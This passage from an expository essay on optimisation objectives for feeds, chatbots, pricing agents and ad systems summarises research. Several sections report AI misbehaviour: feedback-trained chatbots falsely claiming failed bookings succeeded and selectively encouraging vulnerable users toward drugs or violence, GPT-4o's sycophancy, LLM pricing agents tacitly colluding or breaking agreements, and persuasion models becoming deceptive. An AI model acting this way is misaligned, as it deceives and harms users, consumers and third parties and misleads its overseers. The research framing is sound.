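In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula can remove the problem. They represent a person by a set of possible reward functions, one for each state of mind, and the system's actions can move the person between states. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no course of action is best according to every state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because before he believes in conspiracy theories he never wants to see them, and afterward he always does.

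Most people will side with Bob's earlier self. But the same numbers could describe someone who hates exercise until an app nags them into running and they come to love it, and many people would side with that person's later self. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so whatever makes one change legitimate and the other manipulative must lie outside it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each has a flaw:

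| Who judges each moment | Main flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Bob as he is at that moment | Rewards converting him |
| Bob as he ends up, looking back | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Bob as he was at the start | Tends to lock in his first opinions |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
| Bob at that moment, with a ban on influencing him | May allow almost nothing |
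| Bob now, with no thought for later steps | Permits clickbait |
| One version of Bob that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Often allows only inaction |

Judging outcomes by users' initial wishes doesn't even guarantee that the system will leave users alone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

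The last objective in the table comes closest to a neutral standard, since it permits influence only where every version of the person agrees that it does no harm. For Bob, it permits only leaving him alone, which is the right result. The result is the same for the reluctant runner, but there it is much less attractive. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can't do anything that all its user's possible selves would approve of, this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build it.

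The objection rules out a formula for deciding which changes are legitimate, but it is a weaker objection to using safe shifts as a warning. If a feed scores 7.49 with users as it has changed them and −0.08 with users as they were at the start, someone should find out why, even if they don't believe the users' original state had to be preserved. Putting that starting point into the objective is a problem because the system will then resist good changes as strongly as bad ones.

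### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a feed, because it writes its own content and can adapt every sentence to an individual user. Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. Traditionally they paid people to compare answers, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free and plentiful.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, talk to simulated users, whose feedback came from other language models. After each batch of conversations, they trained it towards answers with a thumbs-up and away from answers with a thumbs-down. Harmful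 behaviour appeared within a few rounds of this training.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users said they were tempted to take drugs, steal or use violence and gave a thumbs-up to encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. The theft and violence would harm people outside the conversation.

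Most real users would not reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second setting with a population in which only 2% of users responded well to it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

Even a small minority of vulnerable users can be enough for training to produce harmful encouragement. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that harmful encouragement gains one point of approval from each of them and loses one from anybody else. Encouraging everybody changes average approval by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.02. Training will tend to find this small gain if the model can tell the two groups apart, and an operator that looked at average approval would see a slight improvement.

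The usual safeguards worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The experiment made manipulation fairly easy to learn, because the vulnerable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real conversations may contain fainter clues. Williams and colleagues also concede that one of their settings, in which the chatbot advised people who were unsure whether to do something harmful, was unrealistic. Even so, the 2% result undermines the hope that a large, sensible majority of raters will keep a chatbot honest with everybody.

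### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon provided a real example when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users immediately complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

Researchers call such behaviour *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement with the user or flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users.

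OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the result, as they do in a ranking score. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

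A flattering answer can score higher than an honest one even when nobody deliberately rewards flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

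OpenAI released the new model after it did well in automated evaluations and users in an A/B test liked it. None of the evaluations used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results, which it later called the wrong decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with employees, reports that the A/B test included several candidate versions, and that the winner stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The test therefore selected for sycophancy, just as the outer loop selected for cooperation in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

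Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from either the cases or the estimate how many of these people would have become ill anyway. But the reports do fit the pattern Williams and colleagues found, in which a chatbot that suits most people seriously harms a few.

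In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This would help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later find tiresome, but not where the chatbot changes what satisfies them. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot for reassurance may be satisfied with it for years.

### The other person in the quarrel

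Flattery can also harm people who never use the chatbot. Many users ask for advice about quarrels with friends, partners or colleagues, who are not there to give their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how flattery affects the other party's chance of an apology.

Cheng and colleagues first found that, across requests for advice, 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. That is a high rate of disagreement, even though a forum's verdict is not the moral truth and this one probably reflects American norms.

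Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on people in two experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict where human judges had found them at fault, and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the judges. In the second, 800 participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, such as by apologising or changing their behaviour.

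| Flattering AI compared with the other one | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

The effects of flattery hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes towards AI, so flattery doesn't seem to work only on gullible people. The flattering answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective, which may explain part of the result.

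The figures for real conflicts are considerably smaller but deserve more weight. A fall of 10% is about half a point on the seven-point scale after a single conversation. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, which people don't always act on. Some participants may also have been right about their conflict and had little to apologise for. Both groups talked to an AI, so the experiment can't show whether flattering advice is worse than no advice. It does show that a developer's choice between two ways of answering affects somebody outside the conversation.

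The last row of the table shows why ratings will not correct this. Participants thought the flattering answers were better, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The friend who is still waiting for an apology cannot rate the answers. Ratings failed to correct the shortcut in the three-post example for the same reason, but here the users may lose too, if the friendship was worth keeping.

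### Training for well-being

OpenAI has described its aim for ChatGPT as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries in 2025 that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that the product is useful. But users may also return because they have become dependent on it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Selling advertising would give any chatbot company another reason to value the time users spend in conversation.

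Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider of language models offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. This mode would be for relationships, habits and hard decisions. Approval of the next answer would remain the objective for tasks such as coding or summarising, where users can judge success immediately.

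Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean anything. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true each time, but over several weeks such replies can delay an honest look at the situation. Ratings of individual answers will never penalise these replies.

The proposal includes three kinds of training signal, listed here from easiest to hardest to obtain. The first scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. The second uses a model that predicts from the first part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their results, such as whether the user later regrets a decision, which requires follow-up over days or weeks. Users would also choose a role for the chatbot.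 A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks along with the user, and a coach challenges them when it matters. The chatbot would explain any disagreement briefly, and the user could always overrule it.

One objection is that well-being is hard to measure and that tracking people's lives invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is hard and ask for minimal data from volunteers. They add that engagement and retention already shape people's lives in the long run without anybody checking how. Another objection is paternalism, since somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. Making the mode optional answers much of this objection, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Others would rather adjust the product and leave the training alone. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting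 such adjustments.

The proposal is a clear improvement on next-answer approval, but it brings back the problem of Bob. A chatbot rewarded when users report little regret can earn that reward by giving better advice or by talking users out of their regrets. Carroll and colleagues classify this as judgement by the person's final self, which they consider more open to manipulation than judgement at each moment. It would be safer to train on outcomes that the chatbot cannot talk away, such as whether someone who wanted to stop smoking has stopped.

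Letting users choose a mode also protects other people less than it protects the user. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering AI, so those who most need a coach may well pick the concierge, and the person they have quarrelled with has no say in the choice. Anderson and colleagues point out that companies optimise for each user's satisfaction and audit the effects on everybody else afterwards, if at all, and they call for constraints on harm to others. But the training signals they describe come from the conversation or from the user's own later life. To learn whether the other person got an apology, and whether it helped, a developer would need information from that person.

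## Effects on producers, competitors and prices

When an AI system flatters a user in one conversation, one friend may not get an apology they are owed. A ranking formula or a pricing program can affect many more people, because creators, sellers and advertisers adjust to it, and their adjustments change what everyone else sees and pays. An objective that covers only one user or one firm omits these effects.

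### Creators who compete for engagement

A feed chooses among posts that already exist, but over time it also influences which posts people make. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between two or more creators. Each makes one item and decides how much quality, *q*, and how many gaming tricks, *g*, to put into it. A trick is anything that attracts engagement but annoys the user, such as a misleading headline. In one version of the model:

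engagement = *q* + *g*

cost to the creator = *q* + γ*g*

value to the user = *q* − *g*/*t* + α

Here γ is below 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. The user's tolerance for tricks is *t*, and α is the value of an item made with no effort. The platform shows each user the most engaging item among those worth at least zero to that user, and the item's creator earns 1.

A creator wins by adding tricks until any more would make the user leave. Users tolerate more tricks when quality is higher, so quality and tricks increase together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are alike, ranking by engagement is never better for them than choosing at random among acceptable items, and is strictly worse if α is positive.

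The table shows this for two creators when α and *t* equal 1 and tricks are free (γ = 0). The values are averages for the item the user sees.

| Ranking | Quality | Tricks | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Creators work just as hard on quality under engagement ranking as under quality ranking, but the tricks they use to raise engagement cancel the whole benefit to users. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users also gained nothing when the operator maximised session length. Here, competition between creators has the same effect without any tuning by the operator.

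Making tricks take more effort can lower quality. If γ rises from 0 to 0.5 in this example, average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators put effort into tricks that they would otherwise have put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms may improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X does, since creators then need less effort to work out what the formula rewards. But higher quality does not necessarily help users, who in this example get a value of 0.08 when γ is 0.5 and 0 when γ is 0.

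With two types of user, engagement ranking can be better or worse than random choice, so the result for identical users does not always hold. The evidence from real posts is also weak. In the survey data that Milli and colleagues collected on Twitter, angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement feed. Immorlica and colleagues interpret this as a sign that tricks and quality tend to occur together, but likes are a form of engagement and a poor measure of quality.

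### Pricing programs that avoid price wars

Many firms use software to set prices that maximise their own profit. Competition normally protects customers, since a seller who charges too much loses business to a rival. This software can weaken that protection without any agreement between the firms.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes a simulated market in which four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.33, no firm can gain by changing its price alone, and each earns 0.08 per round. A single owner of all four firms would charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. If one firm cuts its price from there to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34. But if the others respond by dropping to the competitive price, it soon earns only 0.08 per round, and two such rounds cost it more than it gained from the cut. A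 firm that expects this response may leave its price high, which economists call *tacit collusion*.

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to behave this way. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates from experience how much profit each price will bring. According to Lee, two such programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. They responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, then returned to the high price. Critics replied that such results can arise because the programs have tried too few alternatives, and that other learning rules can lead to competitive prices. There is also field evidence from Germany, where margins in local markets with two petrol stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

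Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it, whereas language models need no extra training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each copy received recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

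Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. One set of instructions included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and another included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price was higher by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the main findings also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2. A chatbot could tell a merchant that it would not collude and still set collusive prices.

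These experiments mostly used the same model for every firm, but real competitors may buy software from different suppliers. Lee tested the cheapest current models from four companies in the four-firm market and ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The last column gives the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that the firms captured.

| Models setting the prices | Average price | Share of the extra profit |
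| --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

GPT's figure is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt the firms as well. In four of the Gemini runs, the price stayed stuck at 3, and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

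Mixing suppliers therefore does not reliably prevent collusion. The market with one agent from each model came close to competitive profits, but two Gemini and two Claude agents colluded more than either model did in a market by itself. With only 20 runs per combination and seven mixtures, some of these differences could be due to chance. Lee also found that the model that raised the price did not profit most. Gemini opened and settled at high prices, while DeepSeek priced a few cents lower and took more of the profit. All four were small models with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, so the ranking may not apply to stronger models.

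Telling the models not to collude may not stop them. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), an experiment where firms chose quantities instead of prices, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. *Institutional AI* also cites work in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harmed the shoppers without any agreement between the platforms and sellers.

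Stronger models have colluded openly when they could communicate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

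### When a competitor's loss counts

High prices harm customers, but low prices harm rival sellers. If an objective counted every rival's loss as damage, it would penalise competition itself.

Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves a day at $4. A more efficient bakery opens nearby, and both now charge $3. If the old bakery still sells 100 loaves a day, it takes in $100 less and its customers save $100. This is a pecuniary externality, because the loss reaches the baker through the price. Some people who would not pay $4 also start buying bread, so the total gain is positive. Smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing is different, because the neighbour's loss is not matched by a saving for the neighbour's customers.

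If an objective counts an established baker's loss when a competitor pushes prices down, it must also count the customers' savings, and the two cancel. For this reason, economists usually leave price effects out when they ask whether a market wastes resources. Social alignment, in Korinek and Balwit's sense, therefore doesn't require protecting everyone from competition.

The losses and gains no longer cancel when sellers can hold prices well above costs. In Lee's market, a move from the competitive price to the monopoly price gives the four firms an extra 0.48 per round and leaves their customers 0.66 worse off. The firms' gain is a transfer from customers, but the remaining 0.18 is lost because the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 1.7% to 23.7%.

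Even when gains and losses cancel, an objective can give extra weight to the people who lose, such as a baker who is poorer than the customers or a displaced worker who can't borrow to retrain.

When a producer loses readers on a feed, the reason matters. The ranking need not prevent a recipe writer from losing readers to someone with better recipes. But if the readers left for a misleading headline, they are worse off too, and the ranking has a defect.

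### Language models that compete for an audience

Competition between persuaders can reward deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices.

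El and Zou compared each trained model with its original in head-to-head contests, where equally persuasive models would each win 50%. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for deception. The table shows the results of training with text feedback. Deception means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other tasks.

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
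| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row. Its abstract also links a 6.3% gain in sales to 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Most messages remained honest, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate, but deception rose in five of the six cases even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

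Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not run this test for the political statements or social media posts.

A seller's higher win rate comes at a rival's expense. If two rival sellers both adopt the trained Llama, each wins half the time again, but the share of their pitches that misrepresent the product rises from 2.3% to 2.6%. Neither can return to the original model alone without risking sales to the other. The harm to customers goes beyond a pecuniary externality, because people who believe a false claim may buy the wrong thing.

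### Who wins an advertising auction

In online advertising, a click predictor helps determine which company reaches the customer. Advertisers usually bid an amount per click, and the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click to estimate what showing the ad is worth. The ad with the highest estimate gets the best slot.

*Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization* (Lyu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three ads. The first has a bid of 10 and a 10% chance of a click, so showing it is worth 1. The second has a bid of 2 and a 40% chance, worth 0.8, and the third has a bid of 0.5 and a 90% chance, worth 0.45. The first ad should therefore win. But if the model predicts a 7% chance of a click for the first ad, that ad's estimated value drops to 0.7 and the second ad wins, a loss of 0.2. An equally large error on the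 third ad, 93% instead of 90%, doesn't change which ad wins.

Ordinary training treats such errors much alike, since it only rewards accurate predictions of clicks. Lyu and colleagues instead penalise the model for ranking two ads in the wrong order, and penalise it more when the ads differ more in value. A perfect click predictor would also choose the right ads, so the new objective helps only because real predictors make mistakes.

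Lyu and colleagues use *welfare* to mean the bid multiplied by the true chance of a click, which measures what showing the ad is worth to the advertiser. A misleading ad with a high bid can therefore increase welfare in this sense while harming everyone who clicks on it.

Advertising in chatbot answers makes that omission harder to ignore, because the ad changes the answer itself. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the user in the objective. Its example is a food court chatbot that recommends places to eat. Restaurants pay for influence over its answers, and the platform sets each restaurant's influence to maximise the total value to the advertisers and the user. If a restaurant has too much influence, the answer becomes pushy and annoys the user.

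The platform has to know what each answer is worth to each restaurant, but a restaurant can exaggerate that value. Liu and colleagues therefore use a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* payment, which charges each advertiser the amount by which its presence reduces the total value everyone else gets. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Thai restaurant | Sichuan restaurant | User | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
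| Leaves out the Thai restaurant | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Mentions both calmly | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| Pushes the Thai restaurant | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The platform chooses the calm answer. The others get 9 but would have had 10 without the Thai restaurant, so the restaurant pays the difference of 1 and keeps a gain of 4. Suppose the restaurant claims that the pushy answer is worth 12 to it instead of 7. That answer's apparent total rises to 15, so the platform chooses it and the others get 3. The restaurant then pays 7, which is what the answer is really worth to it, so it gains nothing by lying.

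In practice this protection is approximate, because the platform cannot test every setting. The values also come from language models that stand in for the advertisers and the user. If the model standing in for the user assigns high values to flattery, the system will count a flattering advertisement as a benefit.

A company's self-interest can also limit advertising. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that maximises its own long-run revenue from advertising and subscriptions. The company should show an ad only when the immediate payoff exceeds what an ad-free answer would earn later by keeping the user and winning a subscription. Competition strengthens the case for ad-free answers, because annoyed users can switch to a rival. In the simulations, a company that began with many ads and later removed them did not recover everything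 it had lost.

Competition thus favours limiting ads, but in the browser experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues it increased what a platform loses by limiting toxic posts. The difference is that Zhang and colleagues assume that ads drive users away, whereas toxic posts hold their attention. An ad that users don't notice, such as a slight bias in a recommendation, would not drive them away either.

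### An objective for the whole ecosystem

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), a paper from Google, proposes that a recommender should optimise for everyone in its market, including users, creators, sellers and advertisers. Most recommenders choose the best item for one user at a time. The paper starts with an imaginary recommender that knows exactly what every user likes. If the available items never changed, this recommender could show each user the best match, and its choice for one user would not affect any other.

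They then suppose that the recommender can also tell creators what to make. In an invented case, 60 users want quick dinners and 40 want to learn to bake bread, but both available creators make dinner videos. A video is worth 1 to a user if it is on the right subject and 0.2 if it is not. The users get 60 + 8 = 68 in total, but they would get 100 if one creator switched to bread. A system that only matches users to existing videos cannot produce this improvement.

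Real creators decide for themselves what to make. If the two dinner creators now share all 100 viewers equally, the one who switches falls from 50 viewers to 40. The operator would have to make the switch worthwhile, perhaps by promising more exposure elsewhere. Boutilier and colleagues therefore turn to *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good overall result. (The payments in the food court are an example.)

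Such a system would need far more knowledge than a click predictor provides. The operator would have to estimate creators' skills, costs and plans as well as users' preferences, and allow for creators who act strategically to gain exposure. The operator would also have to share some of this knowledge with creators, since each creator sees only a small part of the audience and may not realise that anyone wants bread. Because creators take time to respond, the system would have to plan over long periods, which can also reward it for changing users' preferences.

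Boutilier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few, if any, large platforms optimised at this level. Even their hypothetical recommender would fall short, because it adds up users' enjoyment and ignores fairness and creators' production costs. The operator would have to choose a social welfare function to trade these off. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that this function could also include broader concerns such as polarisation. But people who never use the platform would count only if the operator chose to include them and could measure the effects on them.

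## Adding social effects to a ranking formula

An operator can account for an external effect without modelling its whole ecosystem. It keeps its ranking formula and adds a term for one thing the formula leaves out, such as how hostile a post is towards the other political side. Large platforms have done this for more than a decade, mostly to improve their feeds for users. More recently, outside researchers have used browser extensions and an open platform to test terms meant to benefit society.

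### From an effect to a number

Stray and colleagues (2022) describe how a platform's engineers typically add such a term, using the example of a news app that wants to show people more political viewpoints. In outline, the steps are:

1. Choose an effect and look for evidence that the feed can change it. People sometimes reject opposing views when they see them, so a feed with more viewpoints could backfire.
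2. Measure the effect on a sample of items. The team can survey users or pay people to answer a question such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?"
3. Train a model on the answers so that it can predict the answer for every other item.
4. Put the prediction into the ranking, either as a term with a weight or as a limit that the feed must respect.
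5. Run an A/B test. If engagement or another metric falls, people inside the company have to agree on whether the gain is worth it.
6. After the launch, cap the amount by which later changes may undo the gain, and keep surveying people to check that the model still measures the right thing.

Surveys reach only a small fraction of showings, so the feed mostly relies on predicted answers, which can be inaccurate. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. At one platform, predicted survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with real ones, and so explained about 4% of the variation. A signal that weak is little help in judging a single showing, but it can still improve a feed on average.

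The wording of the question determines whose interests the survey covers. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" covers only the reader's interests. In 2020 Facebook also asked users whether posts were "good for the world", and an internal analysis found that users rated posts with very high reach "bad for the world" more often than average. But a driver who called the shortcut in the three-post example bad for the world would still only be guessing how much it harms the residents.

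Some harms can be estimated without asking anyone. In *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Stray (2020) suggests that an online shop could use estimates of each product's carbon footprint to make low-carbon alternatives more visible.

### A weight or a limit

With a weight, the new score is

score = benefit − *w* × harm

Here the benefit is whatever the old formula added up, the harm is the predicted external effect of showing the item, and *w* is a number that the operator chooses. With a limit *H*, the operator solves a different problem:

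make total benefit as large as possible while total harm ≤ *H*

With the score *p*(*v* − *we*), 1,000 showings give the rumour 24 − 60*w*, the shortcut 100 − 90*w* and the recipe 80. The shortcut ranks first when *w* is zero, but the recipe overtakes it when *w* exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. An operator that cared a quarter as much about residents as about drivers (*w* = 0.25) would therefore choose the recipe.

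If the operator underestimates the cost to residents by half, the shortcut scores 100 − 45*w*, and *w* has to exceed 4/9 for the recipe to win. A weight of 1 still gives the right answer, and would do so as long as the estimate included more than 2/9 of the true cost. The same error can change the winner when the net values are closer. If the shortcut's true cost were 0.3 cents per click, its net value would be 70 and the recipe should still win. With a weight of 1, an estimate of half that cost would give the shortcut a score of 85, and it would win the slot.

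Suppose the operator instead limits harm to 45 cents per 1,000 showings. It then serves readers best by showing the shortcut and the recipe half the time each, which gives them 90. The usual way to find such a solution is to subtract λ × harm from each item's score and raise the multiplier λ until the feed meets the limit. Here that happens at λ = 2/9, where the two posts have equal scores.

This multiplier, λ, acts as a price equal to what the last permitted cent of harm is worth to readers. If the operator allowed one more cent of harm, it could move about 11 showings from the recipe to the shortcut, and readers would gain 0.22 cents.

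With a fixed weight on harm, the total harm can vary, whereas a limit caps the total by letting the weight, λ, change. If an election brings a wave of hostile posts that attract many clicks, a feed with a fixed weight will show more of them. Under a limit, λ will rise until the feed no longer does. But a limit depends on accurate measurement. An operator that sees only half of the harm to residents will measure the shortcut's harm as 45, exactly what the limit allows. It will show the shortcut every time, and the real harm will be 90.

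Real ranking formulas often have hundreds of terms and adjustments beyond the basic engagement predictions, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Platforms struggle to work out even which weights keep users coming back, because they would have to test each set of weights in its own large, long experiment.

### How YouTube and Facebook changed their metrics

In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users kept coming back. The company later lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. After three weeks watch time was down by 0.5%, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking.

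YouTube also asks viewers about individual videos and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. People rarely pick anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so one of its surveys offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Stray adds that YouTube began using "social responsibility" metrics around 2015 but had not explained what they measured.

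Facebook announced a larger change in 2018. Research had linked passive scrolling to envy and lower well-being, and talking with friends to feeling connected. Mark Zuckerberg therefore told the product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. A panel of thousands of users reported which content they found most meaningful. Facebook used these reports to train a model that predicted such interactions, and the company moved posts up the feed if they seemed likely to start conversations. A related change to video cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017.

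Stray's main criticism in 2020 was that nobody outside the company knew whether any of this had improved well-being. Internal documents that have since become public suggest it hadn't. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In another test, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.

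In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. A long comment thread may be a good conversation between friends or a quarrel between strangers. The workshop participants thought high engagement was an especially poor indicator of quality in posts about politics and health.

Narrow goals have worked better than broad ones. When Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to its "worth your time" question, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months.

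### Approval from both sides

Most of these terms serve the platform's users. *Bridging-based ranking*, which favours items that people on opposing sides value, also gives some weight to the people a post attacks.

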